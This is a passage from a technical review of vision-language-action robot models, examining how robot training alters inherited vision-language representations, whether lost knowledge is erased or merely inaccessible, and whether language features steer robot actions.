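Häon and colleagues found that fine-tuning π0-FAST on DROID mainly changed how often action tokens appeared in the value vectors' top lists. They compared each token's frequency before and after using a standard test for the difference between two proportions. The action tokens appeared about equally often before fine-tuning, but afterwards some were much more common than others, as one would expect if the model had specialized in the movements that DROID requires.

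Instruction words changed much less. Häon and colleagues found that the 200 most frequent tokens in DROID's instructions appeared in the value vectors 1.2 times as often after fine-tuning. The average z-score was 1.0, so a typical token's change wouldn't be significant by itself. Still, there was a small increase even though the model receives these words only as input and never has to produce them. Häon and colleagues suggest that reading instructions during training may help keep the words in the value vectors.

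This seems to be only weak evidence that task fine-tuning leaves semantic features unchanged, because the model may have already seen DROID data before fine-tuning. π0's robot pretraining included DROID, and π0-FAST's may have too. Fine-tuning on a new robot or an unfamiliar kind of task might change the word-related vectors more.

### Drift across three checkpoints

Shi and colleagues study both stages with the same method. They give each of the three checkpoints LIBERO images and a neutral text consisting of "A photo of a robot" followed by the task instruction. At every layer, they average each input's activations over the image tokens (the vision view), the text tokens (the text view) and all tokens (the joint view).

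They then calculate CKA between the same layer in two checkpoints and average it over the layers. For a view $v$ and checkpoints $a$ and $b$, this is

$$\mathrm{DriftCKA}^{v}(a,b) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathrm{CKA}\big(H^{v}_{a,\ell},\, H^{v}_{b,\ell}\big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $H^{v}_{a,\ell}$ holds one averaged activation vector per input. Despite its name, a high score means little drift.

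π0.5 changed most in the text view. OpenVLA largely kept its text view and changed mainly in the vision and joint views. Shi and colleagues describe the change in π0.5 as a reorganization of language into features for controlling the current task. CKA does show a reorganization, but it can't identify what the new arrangement is for.

The pattern is surprising because π0.5's robot training included captions and questions about images throughout, whereas OpenVLA's training scored only action tokens. If training on language kept text representations stable, one would expect π0.5 to have the more stable text view. One possible explanation is that π0.5 didn't start from the PaliGemma checkpoint used in Shi and colleagues' comparison. Its exact starting weights are uncertain, and if they differ from that checkpoint, part of the measured drift predates robot training. The text view is also based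 on little variety, since LIBERO has only 40 instructions.

The result for OpenVLA is easier to explain. Its image tokens come before the text, and each token can only use information from earlier tokens, so the image activations can't depend on the instruction. The drift in its vision view must therefore come from how the network processes pictures. This fits the OpenVLA paper, which reports that retraining the vision encoder was crucial, and *Don't Blind Your VLA*, which finds that plain fine-tuning on actions degrades visual representations.

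Shi and colleagues also measured CKA between the vision view and the text view within each checkpoint. In π0.5 this alignment varied widely across layers and checkpoints. In OpenVLA it was smoother and often weaker, with high values mostly near the first and last layers. They suggest that the difference comes from attention, because π0.5 lets image and text tokens attend to each other in both directions. This explanation is a guess, since the comparison covers only two models, which also differ in size, training data and backbone.

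### How much drift is a lot?

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no baselines from random features or shuffled inputs. Without such a baseline, it is hard to know what counts as a low score, because the chance level of CKA depends on the model, the view and the number of inputs.

For this reason, Shi and colleagues limit their claims to relative differences. This helps only if the chance levels are similar. Averaged text activations probably vary along fewer directions than averaged image activations. If so, the two views have different chance levels, which could account for some of the gap between them. Shuffling the inputs would settle this with little computation. Grant and colleagues did this for two layers of π0.5's action expert and found a CKA of 0.79 with matched inputs and 0.02 with shuffled ones.

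Even a score well above chance needs a second baseline, because any further training changes a network. Researchers could train PaliGemma on more web data for as many steps as the robot model received and measure its drift. If its text view drifted as far as π0.5's, the drift in π0.5 would have little to do with robot data.

Averaging over tokens also hides part of what robot training might change. The mean over all image patches contains little information about where an object is, which a robot needs in order to reach for it. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's backbone activations, one layer at a time, with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of their average over tokens. The model normally completed 87.5 percent of the LIBERO tasks tested. It completed none when they replaced activations in any of the first 13 layers, and 60 to 85 percent when they did so in any of the last four. This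 suggests that in most of the backbone, the policy depends on differences between tokens, which drift CKA does not measure.

### OpenVLA and OFT, layer by layer

Grant and colleagues make a finer comparison, layer by layer. Their second model is OpenVLA-OFT (OFT), a version of OpenVLA that Kim, Finn and Liang released in 2025. It predicts continuous actions instead of generating action tokens, and is trained to minimize the absolute difference between its predictions and the recorded actions. Grant and colleagues gave both models the same images, 50 from each LIBERO suite, and averaged each model's activations at each layer. For each layer, they calculated the cosine between the two averages, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

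They also compared four OFT models, each trained on a different LIBERO suite. This gave six pairs, with 30 images used per model.

| Layer | OpenVLA and OFT | Four OFT models, in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970–0.989 | |
| 1–15 | above 0.999 | |
| 16 | about 0.997 | 0.998–0.999 |
| 28 | about 0.980 | |
| 31 (last) | 0.917–0.938 | 0.973–0.992 |

Grant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reshapes the final third of the backbone and leaves the early and middle layers intact. They attribute the dip at layer 0 to different input embeddings. The last layer differed most in the suite with long tasks, where the cosine similarity was 0.917. The two averages are less than 3 degrees apart in layers 1 to 15 and 20 to 24 degrees apart in the last layer.

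It makes sense that the last layers would change most, because OpenVLA's last layer has to select one of 256 action tokens, while OFT's has to pass continuous values to a regression module. But this comparison doesn't show that the earlier layers stayed the same when the web-trained model was trained on robot data. OpenVLA's robot pretraining could have completely transformed the middle layers before OFT inherited them. Testing this requires a comparison with the original Prismatic model.

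The cosine between averages is also a coarse measure. If a few coordinates are very large for every input, they dominate the average and keep the cosine high even if the other coordinates change. For example, the average vectors (100, 3, 0) and (100, 0, 3) share only their first coordinate, but their cosine is 0.9991. Two details suggest that something like this could be happening. First, the cosine jumps from as low as 0.970 at layer 0 to above 0.999 at layer 1, although a layer has no obvious reason to cancel differences in its input. Second, according to Shi and colleagues' overview of the models, OFT lets tokens take in information from later tokens and receives the robot's joint state, while OpenVLA does neither. These differences should leave some trace in the first 15 layers.

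A useful control would be the cosine between average activations for two unrelated sets of images in the same model. If that also exceeded 0.999, the figure for layers 1 to 15 would mean very little.

Averaging over images also removes what distinguishes one image from another, and a feature is something that varies with the input. CKA instead subtracts the average and compares only the variation. Two checkpoints could therefore have nearly identical averages and a low CKA, or different averages and a high CKA, so the stable layers in Grant and colleagues' comparison don't contradict the drift that Shi and colleagues found in OpenVLA.

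### Why the four OFT models resemble each other

At layer 16, the activations of the four OFT models have cosine similarities of 0.998 to 0.999 with one another, even though the models learned different tasks. The models started as identical copies, so their similarity was 1 before fine-tuning, and training could only reduce it. Because the similarity comes from this shared origin, it is not evidence of universality through convergence, in which networks that start out different become more alike.

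The last layer is more interesting, because there the OFT models are closer to one another (0.973 to 0.992) than to OpenVLA (0.917 to 0.938). Suppose each had moved away from OpenVLA in its own independent direction. The expected cosine between two of them would be the product of their cosines with OpenVLA, or about 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.86. The observed values are far higher, so the four models must have moved largely in the same direction. (The calculation is rough, since the two comparisons used different numbers of images, and it assumes that the OpenVLA checkpoint is the one from which the OFT models started.)

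This shared change arose during robot training. The likely cause is the shared training recipe, since all four models switched from action tokens to the same kind of continuous output. Grant and colleagues likewise conclude that output type reshapes late layers more than the choice of tasks does. Attributing the change to the physical world instead would require finding it in policies that use different output formats and are derived from different models.

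### Why a feature can survive without being useful

All of these studies find that something stays stable, whether it is the rate of meaningful value vectors, OpenVLA's text view or the early layers that OFT shares with OpenVLA. It is tempting to conclude that the robot relies on what it kept. The mathematics of training gives a reason for doubt. Training changes a value vector in proportion to its gradient, which for a loss $\mathcal{L}$ is

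$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \sum_{x} f_i(x)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\, \mathrm{FFN}(x)}$$

where the sum runs over the tokens in the training data. If a value vector is never active on robot data, $f_i(x)$ is always zero, and so is the gradient. The vector then keeps its old value because the policy never uses it. The vector for "javier", "jorge" and "alberto" is a plausible example, since few robot tasks involve given names.

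A feature the robot relies on heavily can also change little during training. If it already suits the task, the gradients from different training examples roughly cancel out, so their average is small. A stable feature may therefore be either irrelevant to the task or already well suited to it. Measuring the activation $f_i(x)$ on robot images would distinguish some of these cases, because a feature that is never active can't affect the robot's actions.

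The training method can also guarantee stability. MolmoBot's frozen vision encoder would score 1 on drift CKA for the same images, regardless of how much the policy used it. For their own tests on a UR5 robot arm, Häon and colleagues fine-tuned π0-FAST for 5,000 steps with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. We would learn little about the effects of robot training from finding the original weights intact in such a model, because LoRA keeps them fixed.

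In many robot models, the action expert receives input from every layer of the backbone. But *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) suggests that the expert doesn't depend on every layer equally, and that it relies on representations that already contain the spatial information for the task. A layer could therefore stay unchanged during robot training and still contribute little to the robot's movements. Showing that a layer contributes requires an intervention, such as steering with value vectors or blocking attention between chosen tokens.

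Drift is as ambiguous as stability, because CKA ignores rotations but falls if training stretches some directions and shrinks others. Suppose a VLM represents colour strongly and position weakly, and robot training reverses the two. CKA between the checkpoints would drop sharply, although a linear probe could still decode both from either checkpoint. The text representations that changed so much in π0.5 may therefore still contain most of the linguistic information they had in PaliGemma.

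## Is lost visual and language knowledge erased or only out of reach?

Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *TwinBrainVLA*, report what looks like total forgetting. They trained Qwen3-VL, an open VLM with 4 billion parameters, on robot demonstrations alone. Its score on POPE, a test of yes/no questions about which objects appear in an image, fell from 88.87 percent to 0.04 percent. The score still fell steeply with co-training, which added one ordinary image-and-text example for every robot example. Scores on three other tests of visual understanding also fell under both kinds of training.

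Yu and colleagues conclude that robot training effectively erases the VLM's general knowledge, but the POPE score is too low to establish this. A model that knew nothing about the images would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing. To score almost zero, a model must either choose the wrong answer nearly every time, which would require knowing the right one, or stop giving answers that the scoring program recognizes. The second explanation is much more likely, because a separate flow-matching module produces the actions in Yu and colleagues' robot models, so robot-only training never rewards the backbone for writing "yes" or "no".

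Robot training evidently left some ability to recognize objects, since a robot model that Yu and colleagues built from the same VLM put a spoon on a towel in 87.5 percent of its SimplerEnv trials. The decline in the co-trained model is better evidence of damage to visual understanding itself, because that model kept training on questions and answers.

A low score can therefore have several causes. The model may retain a fact but no longer express it in words, or its activations may still contain a fact that doesn't influence its actions. Training has erased the fact only if it has disappeared from the activations.

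### OpenVLA and its parent on eight kinds of sign

*Don't Blind Your VLA* looks for damage inside OpenVLA as well as in its behaviour, partly by comparing its attention maps with those of Qwen2.5-VL. These maps show which image patches a model draws on most. In the middle layers, Qwen2.5-VL's attention falls mainly on the object named in the instruction, while OpenVLA's spreads over the background and other objects. However, OpenVLA was built on Prismatic, not Qwen2.5-VL, so the difference may have existed before any robot training.

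A comparison of activations does include Prismatic. It pairs photographs of cups, bottles and knives with questions such as "Do you see cup?" and records the activation vector at the object's name. The paper then plots the vectors with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional vectors as points on a page, keeping close neighbours together where possible. Prismatic's vectors form three separate clusters, while OpenVLA's overlap heavily. The paper calls this a representation collapse.

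The overlap is surprising because the three words alone should separate the groups, but it is weak evidence of erasure. Robot training may only have stretched other directions in the activations, which can also lower CKA. A linear probe could show whether cups and knives are still separable.

The behavioural test, VL-Think, uses a SimplerEnv scene with a carrot and several boards that show different symbols. OpenVLA is told to put the carrot on one of them, for example the yield sign. Prismatic sees only the first camera image and must say whether the board is there and whether it is on the left, in the centre or on the right. The table gives the percentage of correct responses, with an uncertainty of two or three points.

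| What the board shows | Prismatic, answering in words | OpenVLA, placing the carrot |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69 | 69 |
| Shape | 59 | 40 |
| Odd or even number | 45 | 43 |
| Laundry symbol | 37 | 30 |
| Traffic sign | 48 | 29 |
| Direction of an arrow | 47 | 26 |
| Weather icon | 62 | 32 |
| Public-information sign | 62 | 24 |

OpenVLA kept its knowledge of colour, but its knowledge of traffic signs, arrows, weather icons and public-information signs appears to have fallen sharply. According to the paper, this may be because training on robot recordings still uses colour but includes none of these symbols. Prismatic itself did poorly on odd and even numbers, so OpenVLA had little to lose there. If each scene has three boards, as the answer options suggest, random choice would succeed about a third of the time. OpenVLA did no better than that on any of the five kinds of symbol from laundry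 symbols down.

The tests were different, since Prismatic answered in words and OpenVLA had to move a carrot. OpenVLA could place the carrot on the right board when the instruction named a colour, so poor motor control doesn't explain its failure with the yield sign. But OpenVLA's robot data contains nothing like an instruction about a yield sign. The model might still represent the sign correctly without having learned to connect that representation to an arm movement.

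Another measurement in the paper suggests that task fine-tuning does limited damage to general visual features. A linear classifier trained on OpenVLA's visual features sorted photographs into 100 ImageNet categories with 79.9 percent accuracy before task fine-tuning and 77.5 percent afterwards. Guessing would score 1 percent, so nearly all of the information remained, although the paper calls the loss substantial. This comparison covers only task fine-tuning.

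### Answering questions by placing a cube

*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to a wider range of knowledge. In its benchmark, Act2Answer, a simulated robot sees two pictures on a table and receives an instruction such as "Put the cube on the more smiling person". It answers by placing the cube on one picture. The 1,720 questions come from five existing benchmarks, four of which test VLMs. Each question is asked twice, with the pictures swapped the second time, so a robot that always chooses the left side scores 50 percent.

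Kachaev and colleagues studied seven VLAs. They report placement scores for six and examine only the internal activations of the seventh, SmolVLA. In the table, all scores are percentages, and Prismatic again answers a written question about the first image. A score has to be about 6 points away from 50 to be distinguishable from chance in most categories, and about 8 points away for celebrities, which have fewer questions.

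| Category | Prismatic (VLM) | OpenVLA | π0 | SpatialVLA | InternVLA-M1 | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96 | 89 | 86 | 87 | 90 | 91 | 89 |
| Shape | 85 | 64 | 49 | 83 | 66 | 82 | 81 |
| Symmetry | 67 | 45 | 46 | 45 | 43 | 58 | 37 |
| Attribute | 59 | 51 | 50 | 48 | 49 | 52 | 63 |
| State | 61 | 49 | 48 | 50 | 53 | 50 | 59 |
| Counting | 52 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 48 | 48 | 51 |
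| Time on a clock | 96 | 49 | 48 | 46 | 49 | 52 | 77 |
| Emotion | 82 | 48 | 51 | 47 | 53 | 63 | 72 |
| Public information | 75 | 49 | 46 | 51 | 54 | 64 | 88 |
| Traffic signs | 76 | 46 | 48 | 57 | 53 | 57 | 80 |
| Celebrities | 99 | 50 | 38 | 55 | 52 | 68 | 94 |
| Living world | 82 | 52 | 45 | 49 | 58 | 56 | 77 |

All six robots did well on colour, so they could understand the basic instruction and carry out the movement. OpenVLA was at chance in ten of the other eleven categories. It could not choose between two celebrities, although Prismatic identified them almost perfectly. Kachaev and colleagues used the released OpenVLA checkpoint for these scores, so robot pretraining was enough to produce the failure without task fine-tuning.

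The scores don't show a loss in every case. Prismatic was at chance on counting, so OpenVLA had no demonstrated counting ability to lose. For π0, the comparison can't show whether anything was lost, because PaliGemma, the VLM it was built on, scored between 47 and 53 percent in all twelve categories. PaliGemma scored 47 percent even on colour, where π0 scored 86. It can surely distinguish colours, so the written question must have failed to elicit that ability. The POPE score has the same problem, but here it affects the original VLM, before any robot training.

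Magma's results show that a robot model can pass the test, with scores of 94 percent on celebrities and 88 percent on public-information signs. Its developers trained it on images and text together with robot data, and Kachaev and colleagues associate such co-training with better scores. But co-training can't be the whole explanation, because InternVLA-M1 also had it and, apart from colour and shape, scored above chance only on the living world, and only slightly.

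Many of the scores near 50 percent reflect a strong preference for one side. On symmetry questions, SpatialVLA succeeded 90 percent of the time when the correct picture was on the left and never when it was on the right. On traffic signs, InternVLA-M1 scored 87 percent with one arrangement and 20 percent with the other. On these questions, the instruction barely affected which picture the robot chose.

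Part of the gap between VLMs and robots also comes from the wording of the prompt. When Kachaev and colleagues replaced the VLMs' question with a command to put a cube on the object, Qwen3-8B's score on emotions fell from 86 to 55 percent. InternVL3.5-8B lost only 7 points, so the effect depends heavily on the model. The physical set-up also affects scores. Enlarging the picture tiles by 40 percent lowered OpenVLA's colour score from 89 to 71 percent, although its knowledge of colour had not changed.

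For the same reason, the effects of further fine-tuning are hard to interpret. Supervised training on a small pick-and-place dataset lowered OpenVLA's score on clock times from 49 to 37 percent. OpenVLA was already at chance before this training, so it had no usable knowledge of clocks to lose. The drop must come from something else, such as more cubes landing outside both pictures, which counts as a failure.

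### Signals that never reach the arm

Kachaev and colleagues tested whether the robot models still contained the answers by training linear probes on each layer to predict which side held the correct picture in four categories (attributes, states, emotions and counting). Probes on OpenVLA's best layer averaged 68.7 percent accuracy across these categories, while the model's cube placements averaged 49 percent. Probe accuracy was usually highest in the middle layers and lower near the layers that produce actions. In π0, probes reached 65.0 percent on the best backbone layer but only 55.4 percent on the best layer of the action expert.

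This is the most direct evidence that some of the missing knowledge is out of reach rather than erased. OpenVLA's probe accuracy is slightly higher than the 63.5 percent that Prismatic averages when it answers in words, although the two numbers come from different tests and aren't strictly comparable.

How much knowledge remains is less certain. Reporting the best of many layers inflates the accuracy, as it does for similarity scores. The link between certain visual features and a smile could also come from training the probe, in which case the backbone encodes those features but not whether the person is smiling. Measuring the loss would also require running the same probe on Prismatic and PaliGemma. If the probe reached 95 percent accuracy on Prismatic's best layer, robot training would have removed a lot of knowledge, whereas 70 percent would mean it had removed almost none.

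### A robot that receives instructions in Greek

An experiment with Greek instructions avoids part of this difficulty because the researchers froze the weights that process language. In *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies*, Kirouane, Giaples and Petrocheilos (2026) used Cosmos3, an open system that generates both video and robot actions and reads instructions through Qwen3-VL-8B, a multilingual VLM. They trained only the modules that produce actions. If the robot demonstrations are all in English, any Greek the policy understands has to come from pretraining.

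After English-only training, the policy succeeded on 98.2 percent of English instructions and 9.0 percent of Greek ones. The test suite, LIBERO-Goal, puts ten possible goals in one scene, so picking a goal at random would succeed 10 percent of the time. Two more runs with different random seeds both gave 9.2 percent in Greek. Robot training never changed the VLM's weights, so it could not have erased any knowledge of Greek. The policy had no working connection from Greek instructions to actions.

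The test suite needed several goals per scene, because otherwise a policy could succeed by recognizing the scene and doing the usual task. On another suite, where each scene has only one trained goal, a policy scored 84.6 percent with Greek instructions. When Kirouane and colleagues gave it the Greek instruction for a different task, it still achieved the original goal 82.6 percent of the time. They therefore ran this wrong-instruction control throughout and counted only success above the control's rate as evidence of understanding. On the ten-goal suite, the English-only policy succeeded 7.6 percent of the time with wrong Greek instructions, almost the same as with correct ones.

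Adding Greek versions of the instructions to the demonstrations, with the VLM still frozen, raised success on Greek instructions to 48.6, 80.2 and 55.2 percent across three seeds, while the wrong-instruction control stayed below 5 percent. So the frozen VLM at least produced different activations for different Greek sentences, and the action modules could learn to use them.

This doesn't require the VLM to understand Greek. With only ten sentences, the action modules might memorize which activation pattern goes with which goal. Kirouane and colleagues tested the policies on a second Greek translation by a different language model. Success fell by 23.3 points on average but stayed well above the control, which suggests some ability to handle new wording. However, three of the ten new sentences differed from the old ones only in accents or punctuation, so part of the remaining success didn't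 require generalization.

The result was more modest on a larger suite of ninety tasks. The policy trained in both languages succeeded on 62.5 percent of English instructions and 27.4 percent of Greek ones. As a control, it was also given wrong Greek instructions, and it still succeeded 20.5 percent of the time. The margin over this control was between 6.7 and 7.1 points for all three seeds. A policy trained only on Greek demonstrations never exceeded its own control by more than 2.7 points. Demonstrations in English seem to have helped the policy use Greek, although three seeds are too few to be confident of this.

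The policy's failures also suggest that the knowledge is out of reach rather than erased. Kirouane and colleagues checked what the robot had done by the end of each failed episode on the ten-goal suite. In 82 percent of the failures with Greek instructions, it had completed a different task. None of the failures with English instructions ended that way. The robot could perform the movements but had selected the wrong goal. This check covers one policy from one training run.

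Unfreezing the VLM so that robot training could adjust its weights made performance worse. Greek success fell to 18.0, 13.4 and 29.8 percent across the three seeds, even though the demonstrations included Greek, and English success fell to 82.4 percent in the first run. Kirouane and colleagues infer that training on a small amount of robot data damaged the pretrained language representation. This is plausible, but they tried only one aggressive setting, with a single learning rate for nearly every part of the language network. They also didn't examine the altered activations, so they can't say whether Greek distinctions disappeared or became harder for the action modules to use. Freezing the altered VLM and training new action modules on it would help distinguish these two possibilities.

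The experiment suggests that a robot may be unable to use the knowledge in a frozen VLM until demonstrations connect that knowledge to actions, so a model can fail a test without having forgotten anything. It also suggests that changing the pretrained weights can reduce performance further. Erasure could explain only that additional loss.

### Forgotten robot tasks and fast relearning

Relearning speed is another way to look for hidden knowledge. If a model relearns something much faster than it first learned it, some trace probably remained. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) applies this idea to robot tasks. The researchers trained π0 and GR00T N1.5 on sequences of ten LIBERO tasks and measured how much success on each task fell after later training.

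The resistance to forgetting in the title depends on experience replay, in which a model keeps training on a stored sample of data from earlier tasks. With 20 percent of the old data stored, π0 improved on earlier tasks by 1.6 points on average, while GR00T N1.5 lost 2.7 points and a small transformer policy trained from scratch lost 24.5. With 2 percent stored, the pretrained models lost roughly 10 to 20 points and the small policies 40 to 50.

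Without replay, the pretrained models forgot heavily, losing an average of 70 points (π0) and 75 points (GR00T N1.5) on LIBERO-Object. With the larger store of old examples, a version of π0 trained entirely from scratch also showed no net forgetting, but it learned the tasks less well. Its average success rate was 65.5 percent, compared with 86.3 percent for the fully pretrained π0. Pretraining made the clearest difference to forgetting when the store was small.

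None of these scores measures web knowledge, because the earlier tasks were all from LIBERO and replay used data from those same tasks. A policy could retain all ten tasks and still forget every traffic sign and celebrity it had learned from the web. The finding that VLAs resist forgetting is therefore consistent with the losses in VL-Think and Act2Answer. Without replay, policies quickly forgot even the robot tasks, and a model trained only on robot data gets no replay of its web training.

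The researchers also tested which part of π0 had forgotten, storing only ten samples per task so that forgetting was severe. They combined the backbone from after training on a new task with the action expert from before it, then did the reverse. The new backbone hurt performance on the old task more than the new action expert did, so much of the forgetting involved the backbone. Some of the drop may come from mismatch, because an action expert trained with one version of the backbone receives unfamiliar activations from another. In that case, the backbone might still represent the old task, but in a form the older action expert can't use.

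In the relearning test, the researchers started from the backbone after it had been trained on the next task, then retrained the model on the earlier task using that task's full dataset. π0 regained its previous peak performance in 6 to 11 percent of the original number of training steps. The small transformer needed more steps than it had the first time on three of the four suites, and a third as many on the fourth.

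π0 clearly retained something useful, but not necessarily knowledge of the forgotten task. Before retraining, its backbone had seen additional LIBERO tasks with the same robot and simulator, so it might have learned any LIBERO task faster. A good control would be a backbone that skipped the task in question but learned the one after it. If that backbone also needed only 7 percent of the steps, general familiarity with LIBERO would explain the speed. The backbone would also have less to recover if the action expert retained what it had learned about the old task.

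A similar test could clarify the POPE result if the retraining examples leave out the knowledge being tested. Researchers could take the version of Qwen3-VL that scored 0.04 percent, train it briefly on yes/no questions about kitchen objects, and then ask it about animals. This would get the model answering again without teaching it what a giraffe looks like. If its score on animals returned to nearly 90 percent, the knowledge must have survived robot training. If it answered every question but scored close to 50 percent, its knowledge of animals was probably gone.

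## Do inherited features drive the robot's actions?

A feature inherited from pretraining may remain after robot training and still have no effect on how the robot moves. To test for an effect, researchers have to change the feature while the model is running and check whether the robot's actions change.

### Why a readable feature may be unused

Suppose a policy's last step computes the action as $u = Ma$, where $a$ is the activation vector and $M$ is a fixed matrix. A linear probe finds a direction $p$ along which the activations vary with an object's colour. Moving the activations a distance $\delta$ along $p$ changes the action by $\delta Mp$. If $Mp = 0$, the action stays the same, however accurately the probe predicts the colour. In a real network, many nonlinear steps follow the layer under study, but moving that layer's activations along a direction can still leave the action unchanged.

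Grant and colleagues found a likely example in π0.5 by using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to remove features while the model worked on LIBERO-Object tasks. Removing features that distinguished tasks by concept, such as the object involved, left the success rate at 93 percent. Removing features that predicted motor commands lowered it by 14 percentage points.

A feature can also seem unused because the model stores the same information elsewhere. When Grant and colleagues removed single SAE features from OpenVLA-OFT (OFT), this had no effect in 92 percent of the concept and task combinations they tried. They suspect that several features share each concept. When changing a feature does affect the robot's actions, researchers should compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size, because any large enough change to a network's activations disrupts it.

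### Turning up "fast" and "slow"

Häon and colleagues tested whether features that resemble words can change a robot's movements. They chose a set $S$ of value vectors $w_i$ whose top words shared a theme, such as "fast", and held their weights $f_i(x)$, which normally depend on the input, at a constant $\alpha$. This changes the feed-forward step's output by

$$\Delta = \sum_{i \in S} \big(\alpha - f_i(x)\big)\, w_i$$

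so the model gets a push towards "fast" whatever its cameras show.

In simulation, the researchers steered a copy of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long. They picked clusters of 10 or 20 vectors by hand, tried six values of $\alpha$ from 2 to 20, and ran each of ten tasks ten times. The gripper moved 27.73 percent farther on average with "fast" clusters than with "slow" ones. The effect size (the difference between the two means divided by the spread) ranged from −0.091 to 1.419, so at least one setting showed almost no effect.

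Häon and colleagues report p < 0.001 for all ten matched comparisons. But with 100 pairs of rollouts, the smallest effect size, 0.091, would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.9, which is far from significant. Perhaps the test counted every time step as a separate observation, although neighbouring steps are closely related. The comparison also lacks a neutral reference, so the gap could look the same if the "slow" clusters merely disrupted the model and the "fast" clusters did nothing.

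In another simulation, pushing "up" clusters in early layers produced an average movement of 0.007 along the y-axis, compared with 0.086 for late layers and 0.098 for all layers. This suggests that words for motion have more influence late in the network. However, LIBERO's simulator normally measures height along the z-axis, so the movement may not have been upward.

Häon and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on a physical UR5 arm. They fine-tuned one copy of π0-FAST to put a toy penguin in a basket, using 75 demonstrations in which the arm carried it at a low, medium or high height. They fine-tuned another copy to put a toy seal on a plate, using 120 demonstrations at three speeds. The training prompts never mentioned height or speed. They then raised six value vectors at a time, found by searching for keywords ("slow" and "safe" for slow movement, "fast" and "risk" for fast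 movement). They compared this with raising six random vectors, adding the keywords to the prompt, and not intervening. Each condition had ten rollouts.

The "low" cluster produced the lowest paths, and the "slow" cluster produced the slowest movements. Adding the same words to the prompt had a weaker effect, and the random vectors changed little. But the "high" and "fast" clusters gave about the same results as no intervention. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already represent its normal movements as high and fast.

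In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered model's actions, while the researchers recorded what the steered models would have done from the same observations. This allows a direct comparison of the predicted commands but doesn't show whether a robot steered to be slow would finish the task.

The English words associated with these vectors very probably come from PaliGemma, since π0-FAST never has to write English. But robot training has changed at least one of the "slow" vectors, whose top ten tokens include four action tokens alongside "slow" and "slowly". Raising that vector therefore directly promotes certain motor commands. The experiment also compared these vectors with only one set of random vectors. A stricter version would choose vectors by their word lists in the original PaliGemma, exclude any that promote action tokens, and compare them with dozens of random sets.

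The UR5 results are moderate evidence that features from language can influence how a robot moves. The model's fine-tuning data had no labels linking "low" to low paths, so the connection must have come from either robot pretraining or the VLM.

### A dictionary learned from text

A more direct test would be to find a feature using text alone and then use it to move a robot. According to Grant and colleagues, *Controlling vision-language-action policies through sparse latent directions* (Khan, Boskov and colleagues, 2025) used an SAE trained on text to steer the gripper of Magma, a robot model, in simulation.

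This matters for inheritance because an SAE trained on text can't learn features from robot images or recorded movements. If one of its directions opens or closes the gripper, something the model represents when reading text also causally affects the motors.

If the SAE learned from Magma's activations after robot training, the feature may not be inherited, because robot training could have created or reshaped it. Researchers could check by looking for the same direction in the language model that Magma started from. They would also need to show that random dictionary entries of the same strength move the gripper less.

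Magma may also be a favourable case, since it was co-trained and did far better than OpenVLA on the cube-placing questions. A text feature that affects Magma's actions might therefore have no effect in a model trained only on robot data. Grant and colleagues' summary gives no effect size or control results, so the finding is promising but preliminary.

### Taking the instruction away

Grant and colleagues tested whether language matters by giving robot models an empty prompt and measuring how often they still completed the intended task. The table shows success rates in percent, first with the correct instruction and then with none. X-VLA is a robot model with about a billion parameters that uses the VLM Florence.

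| Model | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91 → 32 | 91 → 55 | 93 → 6 | 86 → 57 |
| OFT | 100 → 96 | 92 → 58 | 98 → 12 | |
| X-VLA | 100 → 60 | 98 → 48 | 94 → 10 | 88 → 28 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93 → 70 | | 97 → 0 | 83 → 67 |
| SmolVLA | 89 → 0 | | | |

Without an instruction, no model did much better on LIBERO-Goal than the 10 percent expected from picking a goal at random. On the other suites, the task is often clear from the scene, and most models could complete a fair share of the tasks without an instruction.

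SmolVLA failed all 500 LIBERO-Object episodes with an empty prompt, but this doesn't mean that it understood the instructions better than the other models. The LIBERO checkpoint may break down when it receives unfamiliar text. On the easy tasks of MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, a different SmolVLA checkpoint succeeded 82 percent of the time without a prompt and 85 percent with one.

A model's actions can also depend on the instruction without the model understanding it. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. Yet a linear probe on its activations could identify the kind of prompt (correct, empty, negated and so on) with over 99 percent accuracy, so the model represented the difference between "do" and "do not" in some form but didn't act on it.

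### Putting the goal back

Grant and colleagues then tested whether they could restore the goal from inside the network. They replaced the instruction with meaningless function words of the same length. At each token position $t$, they measured the average difference between the backbone's activations with the real instruction and with the filler. For π0.5, they averaged these differences into a single unit direction $\hat d$ and added it to every instruction token's activation $h_t$:

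$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \rho\,\lVert h_t\rVert\,\hat d$$

Here $\rho$ sets the strength of the push. The other models in the table had a separate difference added at each position. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot achieved the chosen goal.

| What the model received | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 | X-VLA | SmolVLA | OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real instruction | 93 | 91 | 96 | 92 | 100 |
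| Filler words | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Filler plus the goal's difference | 75 | 93 | 56 | 52 | 27 |
| Filler plus a random push | 4 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| Filler plus another goal's difference | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The edit worked well in π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, and partly in X-VLA and SmolVLA. The control using another goal's difference shows that the robot needed this goal's activations, not just any instruction-like change. In π0.5, the edit worked at layer 2 of the backbone, after attempts at layers 9 and 13 had failed. The model therefore seems to process the instruction in early layers and pass the information to other tokens.

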